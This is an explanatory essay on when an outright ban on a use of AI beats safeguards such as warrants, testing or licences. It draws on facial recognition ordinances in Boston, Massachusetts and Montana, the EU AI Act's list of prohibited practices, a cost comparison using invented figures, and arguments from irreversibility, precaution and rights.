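# When to ban a use of AI outright: criteria, precedents and the case of frontier AI

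## What a ban on a use of AI is, and what the alternatives are

A ban on a use of artificial intelligence (AI) forbids that use whatever safeguards the user offers, apart from any listed exceptions. Most AI regulation instead allows risky uses on conditions, such as testing, human review, disclosure or a licence. This is usually called mitigation. Legislators have taken both approaches, sometimes within one state, to police use of facial recognition, which is software that identifies people from images of their faces.

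Boston banned its city government from using face surveillance in 2020. The ordinance, printed in Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020), prohibits city departments and officials, and contractors and vendors acting for the city, from obtaining, possessing or using a face surveillance system, or using information that comes from one. An exception for evidence about a specific crime covers only matches that nobody in the city government produced or requested, so a detective cannot get round the ban by asking another agency to run the search. Anyone may sue the city over a breach, and a plaintiff who wins recovers legal fees.

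In a Massachusetts city without such an ordinance, the same detective can lawfully request a search. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 220*, as it stood in December 2025, lets police send a written request to the state police, the registrar of motor vehicles or the FBI. They normally need a court order first, and to get one they must give specific facts that make it reasonable to think the result would be "relevant and material" to an investigation, or would reduce a substantial risk of harm to someone. They don't need an order in an emergency or to identify a dead person. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts counted eight requests to the state police in the year from September 2021, seven with a court order and one in an emergency.

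### The range of instruments

A judge's approval is one of several ways to restrict a use without forbidding it. In rising order of strictness, the main options are disclosure, testing and human review, a licence, a moratorium, a ban with exceptions and a total ban. Each step changes what the user may do, and who has to prove something to whom. Many of the examples here come from Montana's 2023 law on government use of facial recognition, which contains all of these except the moratorium.

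A disclosure rule lets people use AI as long as they tell someone. In Montana, police who used facial recognition on a criminal defendant must tell the defendant before trial (Counsel Stack, *§ 44-15-107*, 2026). A New Jersey appeals court imposed a similar duty in 2023 (Laperruque, *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, 2025). Under such a duty, police don't have to prove anything before they search. It is up to the defendant to use the information, for instance to argue that the photograph was too poor for a reliable match.

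Rules on testing and human review require the user and the vendor to show that they meet certain standards, but they don't need permission for each search. Colorado and Virginia set testing and accuracy standards. Montana requires human review before an adverse final decision, and police there cannot use a match as their sole ground for probable cause. Detroit's police accepted a stricter rule in a legal settlement with Robert Williams, the first person known to have been jailed because of a facial recognition error. According to Laperruque, they must now find corroborating evidence before they put a matched person in a photo lineup.

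Under a licence, the applicant has to persuade somebody outside to agree, and how hard that is depends on the standard. Montana police need a warrant to run a facial recognition search. According to the text of the law on the legal site FindLaw, they must have probable cause to believe that the person in the image committed, suffered or witnessed a serious crime. In an emergency they may search first, but they must get the warrant within 24 hours. Massachusetts has a lower standard, which the ACLU of Massachusetts (2023), a civil liberties group that campaigns for a warrant rule, called "an extremely low threshold". A state commission had recommended requiring a warrant, and the Massachusetts Legislature's *House No. 4640* (2025), a bill that a committee has endorsed, would rewrite the law along the lines the commission recommended.

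A licence can also cover a whole tool. San Francisco's city code bans facial recognition by city departments but licenses their other surveillance technology. A department files an impact report, a city technology committee drafts a policy and considers it at a public hearing, and the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, votes on it. If the board does nothing, the department may not go ahead. Since a 2024 amendment, however, the police may start using a new tool, submit a policy within a year, and carry on unless the board votes the policy down. This is still formally an approval procedure, but opponents of a police tool must now win a board vote to stop it.

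A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met, and the choice between them can determine what happens if legislators do nothing. California's ban on facial recognition with police body cameras expired in January 2023. Keeping it required a new law, which its supporters still did not have two years later. WBZ NewsRadio's *Boston To Ban Face Surveillance Technology* describes a bill that would have halted government face surveillance across Massachusetts until the legislature set safeguards, so inaction would have kept the ban in place.

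A temporary halt can also turn into a permanent one. In September 2026 the city council of New Bedford, Massachusetts, passed a temporary ordinance that kept the city's licence-plate cameras switched off. One councillor wanted regulation and no permanent ban, according to Lennon's *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown* (2026). Two months later the council voted eight to three to override the mayor's veto and ban the city's use of the cameras, according to *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (Focal News, 2026).

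Under a ban with exceptions, the user has to show that the case fits an exception, and evidence that the system is accurate or the staff well trained does not help. Montana Legislature's *44-15-105. Prohibition of facial recognition technology, MCA* (2023) forbids public bodies to use facial recognition except where two other sections allow it, one of which covers police warrants. The same provision therefore works as a licence for a detective investigating a murder and as a plain prohibition for an agency that wants to scan visitors' faces. How much a ban with exceptions differs from a licence depends on how wide the exceptions are.

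Montana also has a ban without exceptions. *44-15-104. Prohibition of continuous facial surveillance, MCA* (Montana Legislature, 2025) bars every state and local agency from monitoring public places or collections of images by matching the faces in them against a prepared list. An agency can't do this even with a warrant, so the legislature would have to change the law to allow it.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, spreads similar instruments over four levels of risk. The top level is "unacceptable risk", for which the European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, applies from December 2026. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as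 software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, which the Act allows only if they meet set requirements. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for many of these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The third level, limited risk, mainly carries duties to disclose, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The lowest level covers uses with few duties or none, and *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives spam filters and computer games as examples. Most systems that escape a prohibition through an exception count as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

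### The technologies

Facial recognition software derives data from the shape and features of a face and compares it with data from other images. In one-to-one verification, the software checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's. In one-to-many identification, police compare an image of an unknown person with a database, perhaps of driving-licence photographs. The software usually returns a list of candidates, and an officer has to decide which, if any, is the right person.

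The EU's AI Act defines remote biometric identification as recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The definition excludes verification, which checks that people are who they claim to be. According to *Recital 17*, an explanatory passage of the Act, this is because verification probably has only a minor effect on people's rights, whereas identification systems may process large numbers of people without their active involvement. Boston's definition of face surveillance covers both identification and verification, so the city council had to write a separate exception for officials who unlock their phones with their faces.

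Identification can be live or retrospective. A live system (the Act's term is "real-time") captures faces, compares them and identifies people without significant delay, for instance as they walk past a camera. A system with a short delay still counts as live, so that police cannot avoid the rules by waiting briefly. A retrospective search uses existing pictures or footage. The Act prohibits live identification by police in public places, with exceptions, and treats retrospective identification as high-risk. Under *Article 26* of the Act, police who search retrospectively for a particular suspect must request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours. They need no authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts. Untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person are prohibited.

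Montana Legislature's *44-15-103. Definitions, MCA* (2025) defines continuous surveillance to include scanning stored video as well as live footage, so police there cannot avoid the definition by recording first and searching later.

Predictive policing means using data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. A place-based system typically uses records of past offences to mark the streets or blocks with the highest estimated risk of, say, burglary, so that commanders can send patrols there. A person-based system uses information such as arrest records to give individuals a risk score or produce a list of names. Of the two, the EU's list of prohibited practices mentions only predictions about individuals.

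Each of these systems does one kind of job. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines such a model by its "significant generality", meaning that it performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and that developers can build it into many different products. The same article distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or model and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses a system in the course of its work. If a hospital uses a chatbot that a software firm has built on another company's model, the hospital is the deployer, the software firm is the provider of the chatbot, and the other company is the provider of the model. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that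 anyone can download and run it.

### What a ban can aim at

None of the laws described here bans AI from a whole domain, such as policing or education, though people often describe them that way. Such a ban would stop a police force from using AI even to transcribe interviews or blur bystanders in a video. Boston's ordinance expressly allows software that redacts video automatically.

Most bans on uses of AI forbid one practice within a sector. In the EU, an employer may not use AI to read workers' emotions, but may use it to sort job applications if the system meets the high-risk requirements. Similarly, a school may not use AI to read students' emotions, but may use it to score exams if the system meets those requirements. None of the nine EU prohibitions bans AI from an entire sector.

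Other bans apply only to certain users. San Francisco's ban on facial recognition, the first of its kind in the United States, binds the police and other city agencies but not private businesses (Davis Wright Tremaine, *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny*, 2019). Some rules restrict both the practice and the user, such as the EU prohibition on live identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible places.

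The last possible target of a ban is a technical capability. A capability ban forbids making or releasing a system that can do a stated thing, whatever its buyers intend, while a use ban forbids what people do with a system. The AI Act relies on use bans. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that the Act prohibits practices rather than the technology itself, but that the prohibitions also apply to general-purpose systems. Campaigners for "red lines", things they want forbidden everywhere, often mean both kinds of ban, since the term covers how AI systems behave as well as how people use them.

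The two kinds of ban can be hard to separate in practice, because one product often has several functions. While Boston's councillors were drafting their ordinance, the police told them about BriefCam, a video-analysis program that can match faces but can also recognise objects and summarise footage. The police wanted to switch off the face matching and keep the other functions, and they worried that the draft was too vague to let them. San Francisco's code allows a department to keep a device with built-in facial recognition if it needs the device for essential work, did not acquire it for that function, cannot delete the function and does not use it. Boston's exception for redaction software is stricter, since it applies only to software that lacks the capability. The ninth entry on the EU's list is the closest to a capability ban. The European Commission describes the systems it covers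 by what they generate: sexual images of people who have not consented, and child sexual abuse material.

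## When a ban does better than safeguards

A ban gives up most of the benefits of a use of AI to prevent most of the harm. Safeguards keep the benefits but remove only part of the harm, and only where people follow them. The choice therefore depends partly on things a legislator can try to estimate: what the use is worth, how well the safeguards work, and how many people would ignore the safeguards or a ban. Some reasons for banning don't depend on these estimates, especially the view that certain ways of treating people are wrong whatever they achieve.

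### A cost comparison

Let B be the benefit of a use and H the harm it does without safeguards, in the same units. Safeguards remove a share m of the harm when users follow them, and users follow them at a rate c. Mitigation then yields:

B − H(1 − mc) − running cost

The term H(1 − mc) is the residual harm, or what remains after the safeguards people actually apply. The running cost covers audits, inspectors and the time of judges or reviewers.

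Under a ban, a share e of the use survives, because some people break the law and others find a way round it. They are unlikely to bother with safeguards, so the surviving use does its full harm. A ban yields:

e(B − H) − running cost

Suppose that B is 40, H is 100 and m is 0.8, and that mitigation costs 5 to run and a ban costs 3. (All of these figures are invented.) If users follow the safeguards half the time, the safeguards remove 40 of the 100 units of harm, and mitigation yields 40 − 60 − 5 = −25. If a fifth of the use survives a ban, the ban yields 0.2 × (40 − 100) − 3 = −15. Both are losses, but the ban loses less, and either is better than doing nothing, which yields −60. Changing c or e can reverse the result:

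| Rate at which users follow safeguards (c) | Share of use that survives a ban (e) | Mitigation | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −25 | −15 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | +7 | −15 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −25 | −39 |

With e at 0.2, the two options are equal when c is 0.625. In general, mitigation is better when the harm that safeguards remove, Hmc, exceeds the net harm that a ban prevents, (1 − e)(H − B), plus any extra running cost. On these figures, the safeguards have to remove more than 50 units of harm. They would remove 80 if everyone followed them, so more than five in eight users have to follow them.

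Only the product of m and c matters here, so an excellent safeguard that few people follow can prevent no more harm than a poor one that everyone follows. A police officer who approves every match the software suggests without looking at the photographs does not count as following the safeguard, even if the matches are officially recorded as reviewed.

More severe harm favours the ban, but no level of severity makes a ban that most people evade better than safeguards that most people follow. If H is 1,000 and nothing else changes, users must follow the safeguards more than 96% of the time for mitigation to beat a ban that leaves a fifth of the use in place. As H grows, the benefit and the running costs become negligible by comparison, and the ban is better only if e is smaller than 1 − mc, that is, if less of the harm gets past the ban than past the safeguards.

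The formula assumes that the use that continues after a ban is typical of the use before it. But law-abiding people may stop while criminals carry on. If a ban leaves a fifth of the benefit but half of the harm, it yields 8 − 50 − 3 = −45, far worse than safeguards that users follow half the time. Well-chosen exceptions have the opposite effect. If half of the benefit remains but only a fifth of the harm, the ban yields 20 − 20 − 3 = −3.

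This comparison is easy to rig by setting one option as it works in practice against the other as it works in theory. A perfect ban beats safeguards that users follow half the time by 22 units, while safeguards that everyone follows beat a ban that leaves 60% of the use in place by 54. Since c and e are usually guesses before a law takes effect, anyone arguing for or against a ban should at least be equally optimistic in both guesses.

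### Clear rules and cheap policing

How a legislature words a law affects how many people obey it. A law can be a rule, whose content is fixed before anyone acts, such as a speed limit, or a standard, whose content a court fills in afterwards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically cost more to create, because their content must be worked out in advance, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts that later judge them. Where people can find out what a rule means for them more cheaply than they could with a standard, he argued, their conduct is more likely to match the law.

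The difference between rules and standards often helps the case for a ban. "Do not use emotion recognition on your staff" is closer to a rule, while "use it with appropriate human oversight" is a standard, and an employer may need a lawyer to say what is appropriate. Lawmakers draft a rule once, but people have to interpret a standard each time it applies, so a rule saves more work where the conduct is common.

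But safeguards can be rules too. Montana's requirement that police obtain a warrant within 24 hours of an emergency search is as clear as most bans. A ban on a vaguely defined practice, such as "manipulative" AI, is hard to apply and combines the bluntness of a rule with the uncertainty of a standard. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, doubted that anyone could clearly determine which systems met that description in the EU's original proposal.

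Even a clear rule will cover some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. Drafters can add detail to reduce both errors, but a more complex rule is harder to write and to understand. Kaplow treated the choice of how detailed to make a law as separate from the choice between rules and standards, so a ban need not be crude. A legislature can write a ban with careful exceptions, though it then gives up some of the simplicity that made the ban attractive.

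An outright ban may also be easier to police. Suppose a government wants less drinking on Sundays. If it taxes Sunday sales of alcohol more heavily, shops can record them as Saturday sales, and an inspector has to check the books to catch them. If it bans Sunday sales, anyone who walks past an open shop can report it. Conditions on the use of AI raise the same problem as the tax, since somebody has to find out whether the user met them.

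The difference can decide whether anyone enforces the rule. Suppose a campaign group or a rival firm gains 10 from proving a breach, and proving it costs 6 (these figures are also invented). If the breach of a ban is obvious, the group gains 4 and will sue. If it must first spend another 7 to find out whether a user met the conditions, it would lose 3 and won't sue. Raising the reward to 15 would make the conditions enforceable too, and they would then usually be better than a ban because they spare users who do more good than harm. But bigger rewards also attract weak or dishonest cases, so a government can't simply raise them until someone investigates.

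A ban is easier to police than safeguards only if breaches are visible, and people can use software out of sight. Boston's ordinance partly solves this by forbidding city departments to possess face surveillance systems as well as to use them, so a contract or an invoice can be evidence of a breach. Someone who runs a forbidden program on a laptop at home leaves no such record, so a ban on private uses like that may be as hard to police as a set of conditions.

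### Waiting before an irreversible step

The discussion so far assumes that the benefit and harm are known. With a new technology they are often uncertain, and a legislature may be able to learn more before it commits itself. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied this problem for land. A developer can build on a wilderness later, but nobody can restore it afterwards. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) summarised the earlier paper's result, which is that a decision-maker who ignores the chance of learning more will undervalue preservation and be too inclined to build now.

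Fisher and Hanemann applied the same reasoning to pollution. Acting early has extra value because a government can lift its controls if it learns that the lake was in no danger, but controls imposed after the lake passes a point of no return are useless. Fisher and Hanemann noted that when a lake has taken in too many nutrients, a less desirable species may displace the trout, which may not come back even after the water improves.

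This premium is called quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of two immediate commitments. For AI, those commitments are to allow the use now or to ban it for good.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a use brings a benefit of 40 in each of two periods. There is a 30% chance that it also does 100 of harm in each period, and a 70% chance that it does no harm. If the legislature allows the use now and can never withdraw permission, the expected yield is 40 − 30 = 10 per period, or 20 in all. A permanent ban yields nothing. A one-period moratorium yields nothing in the first period, but if the legislature learns in the meantime whether the use is harmful, it can then allow the use only if it is safe. This is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28, so the quasi-option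 value is 8.

The result depends on two assumptions, that allowing the use is irreversible and that knowledge arrives while the legislature waits. Changing them gives:

| | Allow now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge comes with time; use cannot be withdrawn | 20 | 28 |
| Knowledge comes with time; use can be withdrawn | 38 | 28 |
| Knowledge comes only from use; use cannot be withdrawn | 20 | 10 |
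| Knowledge comes only from use; use can be withdrawn | 38 | 10 |

Waiting is better in only one of the four cases, and economists who have applied the argument to AI disagree about which case is typical. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modelled an economy in which some sectors that adopt a new technology cannot switch back after a disaster. They suggested that secondary schools might be one such sector, since language models may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm learning. In their model, knowledge comes with time, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. They found that society should adopt it gradually, and that unregulated firms may adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could produce the ideal pace. Where such taxes are not feasible, it may help to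 ban the technology in the sectors with the most potential for harm until the risk of disaster is low enough.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replied that regulators may learn about harm only by watching people use the technology, in which case delay teaches them nothing. Gans found that if they can also reverse adoption, it can be right to go ahead even when the expected harm at first exceeds the benefit. If the chance of harm in the example above were 50% instead of 30%, allowing the use would bring a loss of 10 in the first period, but it would reveal whether the use is safe, which is worth 20 in the second. In Gans's model, when adoption is irreversible, it is sometimes best to adopt the technology only partially at first, which in practice would mean something like a pilot.

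A moratorium seems to give researchers time to study some harms but keep them from studying others. Developers can test in a laboratory whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon, but they can't easily test there whether teenagers who confide in a chatbot for three years end up lonelier. A moratorium makes sense for the weapons risk if somebody does the tests while it lasts. For loneliness, researchers would probably learn more from a small supervised trial than from a complete halt, although the trial would put its participants at some risk.

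The argument has other limits. It supports a moratorium much better than a permanent ban, since there is no reason to keep waiting once the information has arrived. Its effect may also be small. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation of the forest right. In a separate working paper, Gans found that liability after the event outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability works less well when money can't repair the harm or nobody can find the wrongdoer.

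*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. "Irreversible" therefore needs a narrower meaning if it is to distinguish some uses of AI from others. Death is irreversible in this narrower sense, and so is the release of information that nobody can take back. A wrongly rejected loan application usually is not, because the bank can reconsider it, though the applicant may have lost the house in the meantime.

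### Precaution and the risks of a ban

Some people would go further and forbid a risky activity until its supporters have shown it is safe. They often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) contrasts two well-known wordings. Under the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

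Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions, because both a ban and doing nothing carry risks. If a state forbids a chatbot to give therapy because it might harm a patient, some people may get no therapy, which might also harm them. Read literally, the strong principle rules out both allowing the chatbot and banning it. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one set of risks and overlook the rest. They dislike losses more than they like equivalent gains, they worry more about unfamiliar risks than familiar ones, and they often neglect the wider effects of regulation.

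This is a good objection to "better safe than sorry" as a complete argument for a ban. It also means that B and H should both be measured against what would happen otherwise. If police lose facial recognition, they may rely more on eyewitnesses, who also identify the wrong people. The harm that a ban prevents is the harm of the software minus the harm of whatever replaces it.

But regulators can accept this objection and still act before harm is proven. Sunstein accepted that even a low risk may justify regulation, and that spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster makes sense. The Rio wording withstands the objection fairly well, since it applies only to serious or irreversible damage and asks for measures that are worth their cost. For AI, it would allow a ban on a use whose harm is uncertain but could be catastrophic, provided the legislature has also considered what people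 would lose from the ban.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision can depend on who bears the burden of proof. A moratorium that ends when a developer meets a stated safety standard makes the developer responsible for producing the evidence, whereas a permanent ban gives nobody a reason to produce it. The developer usually has more data and money for this work than the people at risk.

### Wrongs that accuracy does not cure

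Many people think that some uses of AI are wrong however large the benefit, whereas all of the arguments above would allow any use if its benefit were large enough. Suppose that a city scores its residents on their general conduct, including their friendships and how they spend their evenings, and gives public housing to those with high scores. Even if the scores are accurate, one can object that a government has no business judging people's lives in this way, or making a home depend on the result.

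It can be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, the loss of privacy and dignity is a harm like any other and belongs in H. Safeguards against errors do not reduce it, so m is low and a ban is more likely to be justified under the formula. On the stronger reading, the residents have a right that the city may not override just because others would gain more than they lose. That right limits when the city may weigh benefits against harms at all, so no value of B is high enough to justify the use. Whittlestone and Clarke allow for both readings when they write that outright bans may be needed where an application is likely to cause a "level or type of harm deemed unacceptable".

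Imagining a system that never makes a mistake helps show whether an objection is to its errors or to the use itself. Complaints about wrongful arrests from false facial matches would disappear, but the complaint that cameras could follow everyone to church, to a clinic or to a political meeting would get stronger, because a perfect system would track people better. Testing doesn't help much with the second kind of complaint. According to Whittlestone and Clarke, tests can reveal unintended behaviour but cannot identify cases where a system does wider social harm while behaving as its makers intended.

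Few of the rights in question seem to be absolute, which is a problem for the stronger reading. As Whittlestone and Clarke observe, most people would presumably give up some privacy to develop life-saving medical treatments. Someone who opposes live facial recognition may also make an exception to find a kidnapped child. Once there are exceptions, somebody has to decide how serious a case must be, which brings back much of the weighing that the right was supposed to prevent. A right can still be useful if overriding it requires a much better reason than a small net benefit.

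People also disagree about which uses violate a right. In a 2025 working paper, "Performance or Principle", Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to measure how far opposition to AI is a matter of principle. They surveyed 2,357 American adults, each of whom rated a sample drawn from 940 occupations twice, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than humans, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reprints the abstract, adds that the sample matched census demographics by quota and produced 23,570 occupation ratings. That is ten per person but only about 25 per occupation, so the results for any single job are rough.

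In the second round, the share of occupations that people were willing to see automated rose from 30% to 58%, which suggests that much of their opposition was to AI's poor performance. People still opposed automating a small group of jobs however good the AI was, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. These jobs scored high on Friis and Riley's scale of moral repugnance, which measures the belief that using AI for something is wrong in itself, whatever the benefits. The remaining 42% of occupations should not all count as refusals on principle, since people can oppose automation for other reasons, such as job losses.

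The survey is good evidence that some people's objections don't depend on how well the AI performs, but it is much weaker evidence for banning anything. Someone who would never confess to a machine can go to a human priest, and requiring churches to disclose their use of AI would be enough to protect that choice. The case for a ban is stronger where people can't refuse, as with a small child in a nursery or a suspect in a police database.

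Such refusals may also fade with familiarity. The respondents were imagining a superior AI therapist, which few of them can have used. Sunstein points out that unfamiliar risks cause more concern than familiar ones, which suggests that some respondents would relax after a few years of using such systems or knowing people who did. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether they would. Some evidence suggests that moral opposition keeps people away from AI, which would slow their growing used to it. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a blog post about research by de Mello and colleagues, reports that people one standard deviation higher on a scale of moral opposition to AI used it 42% less, and that the conviction came before the behaviour by up to 573 days. The post treats these convictions as feelings that people justify with practical reasons.

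People can be disgusted by a practice that wrongs nobody and get used to one that wrongs them, so neither the strength of their disgust nor its fading shows whether it was justified. A legislator who wants to ban a use of AI on principle therefore needs to say who is wronged and how, without citing how many people find it repugnant. If the only ground is present discomfort, a moratorium with a review date is easier to defend than a permanent ban.

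### Six tests for a ban

These arguments suggest six tests. They are a synthesis, and do not come from any statute or single author. Four are tests of principle, which ask whether a ban is justified:

1. Does the use have little legitimate value? The less good it does, the less a ban destroys. This follows from B in the cost comparison, and Sunstein's objection adds that the alternatives count too. Whittlestone and Clarke use similar reasoning when they suggest prohibiting AI in the command of nuclear weapons, where they see a risk of accidental launch without proportional benefits.
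2. Does it do harm even when the system works? If so, more accurate software will not solve the problem and may make it worse. The main support is the argument from rights.
3. Is there no reliable safeguard? A safeguard is reliable if it removes most of the harm and people really follow it, so this test concerns the product of m and c. The difficulty of policing conditions bears on it as well.
4. Is the harm severe or irreversible? Severe harm raises the standard that safeguards must meet, and irreversible harm can make it worth waiting for more evidence. The weaker form of the precautionary principle supports acting before the evidence is complete.

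The other two are tests of workability, which ask whether a ban can function:

5. Can the legislature define the use narrowly? Kaplow's work on rules bears on this directly. A vague definition loses the advantage of clarity, and a broad one forbids harmless uses along with the harmful ones.
6. Can the authorities detect breaches and stop them? This determines e, the share of the use that survives, and it depends on who can see a breach and whether they have a reason to report it.

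A ban can be justified without meeting all four tests of principle. One justification is that the use does little good and causes serious harm that safeguards don't control. Another is that the use violates people's rights, in which case a government should not do it to them even if it has great value. Severe harm alone is not enough. Surgery can kill, but governments license surgeons because surgery does a great deal of good and hospitals have safeguards that work.

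The tests of workability are harder to set aside, because strong feelings about a harm do not help an inspector find it. A ban that only honest people obey can leave the public worse off than a modest safeguard would. But a ban that some people evade can still be the best option. In the original example, if users follow safeguards half the time, a ban is better as long as no more than about 37% of the use continues. Some would also defend a ban that is hard to enforce because it declares a practice wrong and lets victims sue when a case comes to light. That benefit is real, but it should be weighed alongside the others, and the legislature should not budget as if the practice had stopped.

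## How the European Union decides what to prohibit

The EU AI Act bans the practices listed in its Article 5 but gives no general test for what belongs on the list. The list contained four practices when the European Commission proposed the law in 2021 and eight when legislators adopted it in 2024. An amendment in 2026 extended it to tools that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The Commission has inferred a test from the list, because the Act requires it to consider every year whether the list needs changing. Under this test, the Commission considers whether a practice violates rights and whether other laws already deal with it, but not what good the practice does or whether anyone could enforce a ban.

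### How the list grew

In 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people, whose first job was to write ethics guidelines for AI. Companies and their lobby associations held 26 of the seats, and experts in ethics held four. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were initially responsible for defining what Europe should never do with AI. They held workshops and proposed several red lines, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that operate covertly. Industry representatives then successfully pushed the group to delete the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable". In the final guidelines, from April 2019, the group instead told developers to weigh tensions between principles and document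 the trade-offs. This account comes largely from members who lost the argument, and the lobbyist whom one of them blamed for the deletion declined to comment.

In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) objected that sometimes "no ethically acceptable trade-offs are available". This is close to the view that some rights limit when a government may weigh benefits against harms. If Metzinger is right, a company can't make a use of AI acceptable in such cases by documenting how it weighed the benefits and harms.

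The idea of red lines returned in June 2019, when the same group published policy recommendations. These included a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals and a precautionary approach to especially risky AI, according to *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the organisation ALLAI, whose founders helped write the recommendations. The group also wanted the Commission to develop specific criteria for red lines, as the digital rights organisation Access Now noted in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned some scoring but contained no such criteria.

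The proposal prohibited subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups such as children, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition and similar identification in public places. The last two resembled items on Metzinger and Bergmann's list. The European Commission gave a one-sentence explanation that these uses were unacceptable because they contravened EU values, for instance by violating fundamental rights. It left other manipulation of adults to existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and digital services, so the idea that a ban should fill a gap in other laws was present from the start.

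Two months later, the EU's data protection authorities asked for much wider bans in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). (The EDPB is a board of national authorities, and the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions.) They wanted to prohibit:

- any automated recognition of people's features in public places, live or retrospective, by police or anyone else;
- all social scoring, including by private companies;
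- systems that use biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation;
- police systems that predict whether a particular person will commit a crime;
- emotion recognition, except for certain health and research purposes.

The authorities gave fuller reasons than the Commission had. A camera system in a railway station processes everyone's face to find a few people, and most of the people scanned have no practical way to learn about it or object. Waiting before running the search doesn't remove the harm, because people may stay away from a protest if police can identify them the next day. Limiting the system to serious crimes doesn't help much either, since there will almost always be enough suspects to justify running it continuously. The authorities also thought that having a computer classify people by their future behaviour, independently of their free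 will, was an affront to human dignity.

Most of these are reasons why a system does harm even when it works, or why the obvious safeguards would fail. The authorities objected to AI lie detectors instead because nobody has established their scientific validity. Banning a system that doesn't work gives up little of legitimate value.

Another critic, Glauner (2021), thought that the four original bans were already too broad, and suggested in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* that they might even cover a search engine that used unrepresentative data. He recommended checking whether criminal or data protection law already prohibited each practice, and writing any new ban without reference to AI, since people might do the same thing without it. Avoiding any reference to AI seems right for social scoring, which an official could do with a spreadsheet. It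 is less convincing for live facial recognition, where much of the harm comes from the scale that automation makes possible. The data protection authorities worried instead that conditions such as a requirement of physical or psychological harm would make the bans meaningless in practice.

The European Parliament mostly sided with the data protection authorities. In June 2023 it adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Biometric Update, *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*). It wanted to ban predictive policing and all live biometric identification in public. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) lists other practices it wanted to ban, including the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras, and emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education.

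Parliament then had to negotiate with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the two reached a deal in December 2023. The deal limited the ban on emotion recognition to workplaces and education and restored exceptions for police use of live identification, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It also narrowed the ban on predictive policing, leaving out most such systems, according to EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

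The final text of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains eight prohibitions. They cover harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, some predictions of whether a person will commit a crime, untargeted collection of facial images, emotion recognition at work and in education, sorting people by sensitive traits inferred from their biometric data, and live biometric identification by police.

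The official reasons don't fully explain why the negotiators banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but not at borders. Recital 44 of the Act cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of the technology, and adds that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor. But the science is no better at a border, and a guard has at least as much power over an asylum seeker as a manager has over an employee. Governments may have had other reasons to keep the technology for border control, but the recital doesn't give any.

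### The test the Commission inferred

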